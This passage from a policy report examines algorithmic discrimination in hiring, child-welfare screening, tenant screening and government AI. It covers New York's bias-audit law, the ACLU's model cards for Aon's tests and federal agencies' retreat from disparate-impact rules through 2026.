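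Much therefore depends on how freely staff disagree with the tool. In its first year, a glitch made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones they were shown. Other researchers whom the county cites interviewed screeners and found that some felt pressure to follow the score, and that screeners did not know which data went into it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in a child-welfare system. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it relied too much on old data and lacked context, which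 is close to the ACLU's complaint.

Families have less chance to object. Ho and Burke described a couple with developmental disabilities whose baby the county had placed in foster care. Officials would not tell the couple what score, if any, the tool had given their case. The county says investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence a removal, but it can influence whether an investigation begins.

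In 2023 the Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities, according to Ho and Burke. No outcome appears to be public. In October 2026 the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use and presented its score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, which differs from harm because they may remove a child who was safe or never learn of one who was unsafe.

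### New York's bias audits

New York City began requiring audits of some hiring tools in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary online. The summary gives an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce a score, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but readers often compare the figures with the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

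Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every such audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, copied the results into a public dataset and checked each entry against the original. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had found reports from 18 of 391 employers. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

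In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The quality of the audits varied widely. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in one case the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires.

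Missing information was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.8, so the four-fifths rule does not flag it. Suppose the tool also advances 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women is 50 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all 50 were men, the rate for men drops to 40% and the ratio rises to 1. The published figure is 0.8 in either case. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules forbid auditors to fill such gaps by inferring race or sex.

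The audits do not have to report how many of these unidentified applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the extremes by assigning all of them to one group and assuming that the tool had advanced either none or all of them. In the example, the ratio for women could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unidentified applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group, and when they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

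The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, only one of two employers has a problem:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Pooled audit | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.8 |

Employer B could post the pooled audit, and an applicant would see no warning. Pooling may explain why the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools appeared to share some results. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Measuring scores at the median can also mislead, because the impact ratio depends on the employer's pass mark, as with gridChallenge.

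Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in the ACLU's sample.

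### Working from public documents

The ACLU had neither a model nor applicants' results for Aon's tests. Its staff instead wrote model cards, which are short fact sheets on what a system is for, how it works and how its makers have tested it. The three cards, beginning with the *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), draw on public information, including Aon's documents and independent research. They describe each tool's version and format, when in hiring employers use it, how to read its scores, and Aon's claims about fairness.

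The cards also record what the ACLU did not know. It could identify only one employer that used the tools, which was involved in its client's case and which it did not name. It did not know whether employers had run their own studies of gridChallenge or ADEPT-15, or whether anyone had checked either test for effects on people who belong to more than one protected group. For vidAssess-AI, it could not find a version number, a validation study or an analysis of results by group. Aon's technical documentation for ADEPT-15 was no longer online when the ACLU updated the card in October 2024, so the card cites the ACLU's own complaint instead.

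Developers normally write model cards for their own products and have an interest in praising them, but the ACLU wrote these after filing charges against the developer, Aon. The cards reflect that dispute. The vidAssess-AI card refers to "the discrimination inherent in ADEPT-15" as a fact, although the ACLU had no results from autistic applicants. The cards are more useful as a list of questions for an employer to ask Aon than as a verdict on the tests.

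The ACLU has also described what a proper audit would require. Gerchick and Akselrod published *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing is Key to Protecting Civil Rights in the Digital Age* in 2023, and Gerchick and colleagues cite it among works arguing that New York's audits are not full evaluations of hiring tools. In their own study, Gerchick and colleagues make ten more detailed recommendations for future laws. They say auditors should examine more protected traits, including disability, age and pregnancy. Auditors should also explain where their data came from, measure gaps across the whole range of scores, including the cutoffs employers use, and show how missing data could change the results. Vendors should let auditors run their own tests on a system, which they can do through an online interface without handing over the model.

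Employers should register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency should publish every audit and keep the old ones. The law should also specify how auditors reach an overall conclusion. One auditor in the New York sample declared whether tools had "passed", even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

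Gerchick and colleagues think even all ten changes would probably not be enough. Employers often combine several tools with recruiters' judgment, so a test of one tool can miss discrimination that arises elsewhere in the process. The Allegheny research shows how much staff judgment can matter, since the gap in the scores was more than twice the gap in the decisions staff made with them.

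## Federal rules: what the ACLU asked for, what it got and what was withdrawn

The ACLU has asked federal agencies for much of what New York's law lacks, including detailed audit standards. Its fullest request went to the EEOC on January 31, 2023, when ReNika Moore testified at a hearing on automated hiring. Akselrod and Gerchick helped her prepare.

### Hiring

Moore (2023), in *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems*, used the *Griggs* case to explain why the EEOC could not wait for complaints. Willie Boyd, one of the Black workers who sued Duke Power, knew about the company's tests. He organized his coworkers and filed a charge, and the EEOC's investigation laid the groundwork for the Supreme Court's ruling. Applicants today often don't know about the tests they face. Moore accepted that automated tools could in theory help employers find more diverse applicants,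 but said there were few controlled comparisons with human hiring. In one she cited, a standard AI tool selected 50% fewer Black applicants than humans did.

The EEOC had explained in May 2022 how the ADA applied to hiring software, and Moore asked for similar guidance on Title VII and age discrimination. She also wanted the agency to tell employers how to audit a tool, what to ask the vendor and which tools to avoid. She offered as a model the standards that the ACLU had drafted with the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups. The standards would ban tests that analyze facial movements, tone of voice, emotional state or personality, which would seem to rule out products like ADEPT-15.

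The ACLU got part of what it asked for. In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance confirming that Title VII applies to automated tools and that an employer may be responsible for a tool's disparate impact even if a vendor built it. Akselrod called it "a good step forward" in an ACLU (2023) statement released the same day. The guidance did not cover age discrimination or set an audit standard. In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the EEOC removed both this document and the ADA guidance from its website. Employers' legal duties did not change, but they now have less guidance on how those duties apply to software.

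Moore also asked for guidance on when vendors are liable, the question the ACLU had raised about Facebook. The EEOC did not issue any, but in April 2024 it supported the ACLU's view in a brief in *Mobley v. Workday*, arguing that Workday could be liable as an employment agency, an agent or an indirect employer. The judge rejected the employment-agency theory but let the case proceed on the agent theory, and applicants can still use that ruling whatever the EEOC's current policy.

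EEOC commissioners can open an investigation without a worker's charge, and Moore urged them to use this power against the riskiest tools. The ACLU's *Comment on Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* (2023) repeated the request a week later and praised the agency for making automated tools a priority. The final plan kept that priority. But in September 2025, the EEOC ordered the closure of disparate-impact charges that workers had filed.

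The agency is also abandoning rules that the ACLU wanted it to improve, the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These are the source of the four-fifths rule, and they tell employers how to show that a test is job-related. Moore said critics considered them dated. The guidelines do not address disability or age, and they leave unclear whether an employer can defend a tool with a correlation alone. For example, software might find that people who live near the office stay in the job longer, but living nearby is not a skill and can be a proxy for race.

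The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to review that would rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not yet issued one. The EEOC says rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies use them.

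Moore also referred the EEOC to a 2021 letter in which the ACLU and its partners asked for more record-keeping and reporting by employers, especially on disability. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the main report they already collect. Companies with at least 100 employees have had to file it every year since 1966, counting their workers by sex, race and job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC considers the data "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws". The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they cannot show whether a test rejected people unfairly, but they can help an investigator decide where to look.

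In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Moore had warned that these records contain many errors and over-represent Black and Latino people, and that hiring software makes it easier for employers to check them.

### The case against disparate impact

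Much of this follows from an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because the threat of liability can "incent — and even coerce — employers to make race-based decisions", as quoted in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked for the office's advice, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

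New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam in 2003, and no Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of race.

In her May 2023 statement, the ACLU's Akselrod said employers should use a tool only if they have tested it thoroughly and it measures characteristics relevant to the job. An employer whose test has a large racial gap can follow this advice without balancing the races, by checking whether the test predicts job performance or by replacing it. In 1991 Congress banned adjusting test scores by race. Burrows replied to the Justice Department that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects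 workers of every race. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the department misdescribed how employers and workers prove these cases, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

These replies are convincing when an employer has good evidence for its test. The Justice Department's concern is more reasonable for a small employer that can't afford to study its test and may find it easier to watch the racial makeup of its hires. But better guidance on how to justify a test would make employers less tempted to do that, and the EEOC is removing the guidance it had.

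The opinion would also make these cases harder for workers to win. Courts have made the employer justify its test before the worker has to suggest an alternative. According to the Justice Department, the employer need only show that the practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and the worker must identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

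The ACLU found no study of job performance for gridChallenge. Under the ordinary approach, an employer could lose the case for lack of such a study. Under the Justice Department's approach, the employer might say that a good memory is useful in most jobs. The applicant would then have to find an equally effective test, probably without access to the vendor's data.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims under federal or state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But they will more often have to do so without a federal investigation, which is a serious disadvantage when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

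The Supreme Court could change the law itself. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about race in middle-school admissions (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the justices will consider the role of disparate impact evidence, and their ruling could affect employment cases.

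The FTC gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. This weakens the ACLU's claim that Aon's tests were unfair, but should have less effect on its claim that Aon's advertising was deceptive.

### Tenant screening and credit

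In February 2023 the FTC (2023) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending and credit reports, asked for comments on how criminal records, eviction records and algorithms used in tenant screening affect who gets an apartment. The ACLU sent comments in May. In July the ACLU (2023) asked the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to stop landlords with mortgages backed by those companies from relying on eviction and criminal records.

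A blanket eviction filter is one of the simplest automated decision systems. A screening company searches court records for an applicant's name and reports any eviction case it finds, and the landlord's rule rejects everyone with a case. The rule applies regardless of whether the tenant won, how old the case is or why the landlord filed it, as the HOPE Fair Housing Center (2023) alleged in a complaint about another Illinois landlord, Oak Park Apartments. A tenant whose landlord sued by mistake ten years ago and dropped the case a week later is rejected just like one who lost last month owing half a year's rent.

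ACLU lawyers are challenging a filter of this kind in *Legal Aid Chicago v. Hunter Properties*. Hunter manages more than 2,500 apartments in Chicago, and its website warned that "Prior eviction filings will result in denial", according to the ACLU of Illinois. Legal Aid Chicago, a non-profit that defends tenants and helps them seal old eviction records, sued in July 2023. It alleges that the policy has a disparate impact on Black renters, especially Black women, and that Hunter also unlawfully rejects people because of sealed records.

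The ACLU of Illinois supports the claim with data from the sheriff of Cook County, which includes Chicago. Black people were 33% of the county's renters but about 56% of the people the sheriff served with an eviction case or evicted between 2010 and 2023. Black renters were therefore about 2.6 times as likely as other renters to be served or evicted. Black women were 22% of renters and about 33% of those served or evicted.

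The four-fifths rule would probably miss a disparity like this. Suppose 15% of Black applicants and 6% of others have an eviction case on record. The filter rejects Black applicants 2.5 times as often, but it accepts 85% of them and 94% of the others, so the ratio of acceptance rates is about 90%, above the rule's 80% threshold. The rule is a guideline for employment, and a court hearing a housing case can compare rejection rates instead.

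The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents screening companies, argues in its *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) that eviction and credit information helps landlords judge whether applicants can and will meet the terms of a lease. This argument is reasonable for a recent judgment over unpaid rent, but much less so for a case the tenant won.

The records can also be wrong. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments on Tenant Screening Request for Information by FTC and CFPB* describes a survey in which 76% of respondents had seen missing or incorrect outcomes in eviction records and 47% had seen a record on the wrong person's report. These are percentages of respondents who had ever seen each problem, so they don't measure how many records contain errors.

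No court appears to have ruled on whether Hunter's policy is discriminatory. A federal judge dismissed the original complaint in the *LAC v. Hunter Order of Dismissal*. Legal Aid Chicago then filed its *First Amended Complaint*, which relies on the Fair Housing Act and Illinois consumer-protection law. Hunter asked the court to dismiss that version too, and Legal Aid Chicago (2025) opposed the request in February 2025.

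The agencies did more about errors than about blanket filters. In October 2023 the FTC and CFPB reached a $15 million settlement with TransUnion over claims including that its tenant-screening reports contained inaccurate eviction records. In January 2024 the CFPB advised screening companies not to report sealed records and to include the outcome of any case they report, but it withdrew that advice in May 2025. The Federal Housing Finance Agency announced tenant protections in July 2024, such as notice of rent increases, but no limit on the use of eviction records.

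The Biden administration had also argued that civil-rights law covers screening software. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, mentions that the department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening algorithms. It also cites CFPB circulars that required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their software.

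Both housing and credit regulators have since moved against disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing it from the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed its own disparate impact rule in 2026. Landlords had long wanted changes. *SCOTUS to Hear Disparate Impact Case*, from the National Multifamily Housing Council (NMHC), an apartment owners' group, objects that ordinary checks of income, credit and criminal history could lead to discrimination claims against landlords who intended no harm.

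HUD cannot abolish disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. In January 2026, the court declined to review a ruling for borrowers in a mortgage case that raised the issue, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). Borrowers are more vulnerable to a change in the credit rules, because the court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact.

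### The government's own AI

Federal agencies use automated systems, for instance to help decide benefits claims. Cody Venzke said the ACLU worked on guidelines for this use with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for other federal agencies (Gross, 2025, *AI poses threats of discrimination and violations of civil liberties, ACLU says*). In testimony that suggests what the ACLU wanted, Moore recommended the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary document that called for independent testing, notice and a human alternative to automated decisions.

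OMB made many of these measures binding on agencies in March 2024. Its memo covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, including systems used to grant or cut off benefits. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025 and had OMB rewrite the memo. Akselrod criticized the administration's approach in an explainer for the ACLU that February, and OMB issued the replacement in April. It kept more than the retreat on disparate impact might suggest:

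| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use, and monitoring afterwards | Required | Required |
| Finding and reducing algorithmic discrimination | Specific duty | No specific duty, though agencies must assess effects on civil rights |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | No general duty |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate |
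| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Stopping a system that breaks the rules | Required, with waivers | Required, with waivers |

The loss of notice weakens the right to appeal. If an agency's software wrongly flags a disability claim as suspicious, the claimant may receive an ordinary refusal letter and never ask for a human to check the software's work. According to Gross, Moore said at an ACLU meeting in July 2025 that people who know they are dealing with AI are better able to assert their rights.

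Both memos apply to systems that federal agencies use. States and counties run much of the benefits system, including Medicaid and child welfare, so neither memo would have required Allegheny County to test its tool.

### State laws and preemption

Venzke said at the July 2025 meeting that the ACLU's main goal in Congress is a set of basic nationwide protections that states can build on. Title VII already sets a minimum of this kind. States may protect more people or ban more practices, as long as they do not require or permit anything that Title VII forbids.

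Technology companies and the Trump administration want preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The companies argue that different rules in every state raise costs, especially for small firms. A company selling one hiring test nationwide might need a bias audit for employers in New York City, a separate check for hidden medical questions in California and another review in the next state to pass a law. The administration adds that strict states can in effect set policy for the whole country.

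Venzke's proposal answers only part of this. A strong federal minimum might give states less reason to write their own rules, but companies would still have to follow any that states added. The companies' case is strongest where states require different paperwork for the same purpose, and much weaker as a reason to remove protections that Congress has not replaced.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, without creating federal protections against algorithmic discrimination. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI systems to produce false results to avoid unequal effects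 on protected groups. The administration made a similar argument about employers, and the same answer applies here, because a developer can justify or improve a model without falsifying its results.

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do it. The ACLU was still responding to AI bills in Congress in September 2026. A federal law that preempted only rules written specifically for AI might leave California's general ban on disability discrimination in place, and with it much of the ACLU's complaint against Criteria. A broader law could override that ban too.
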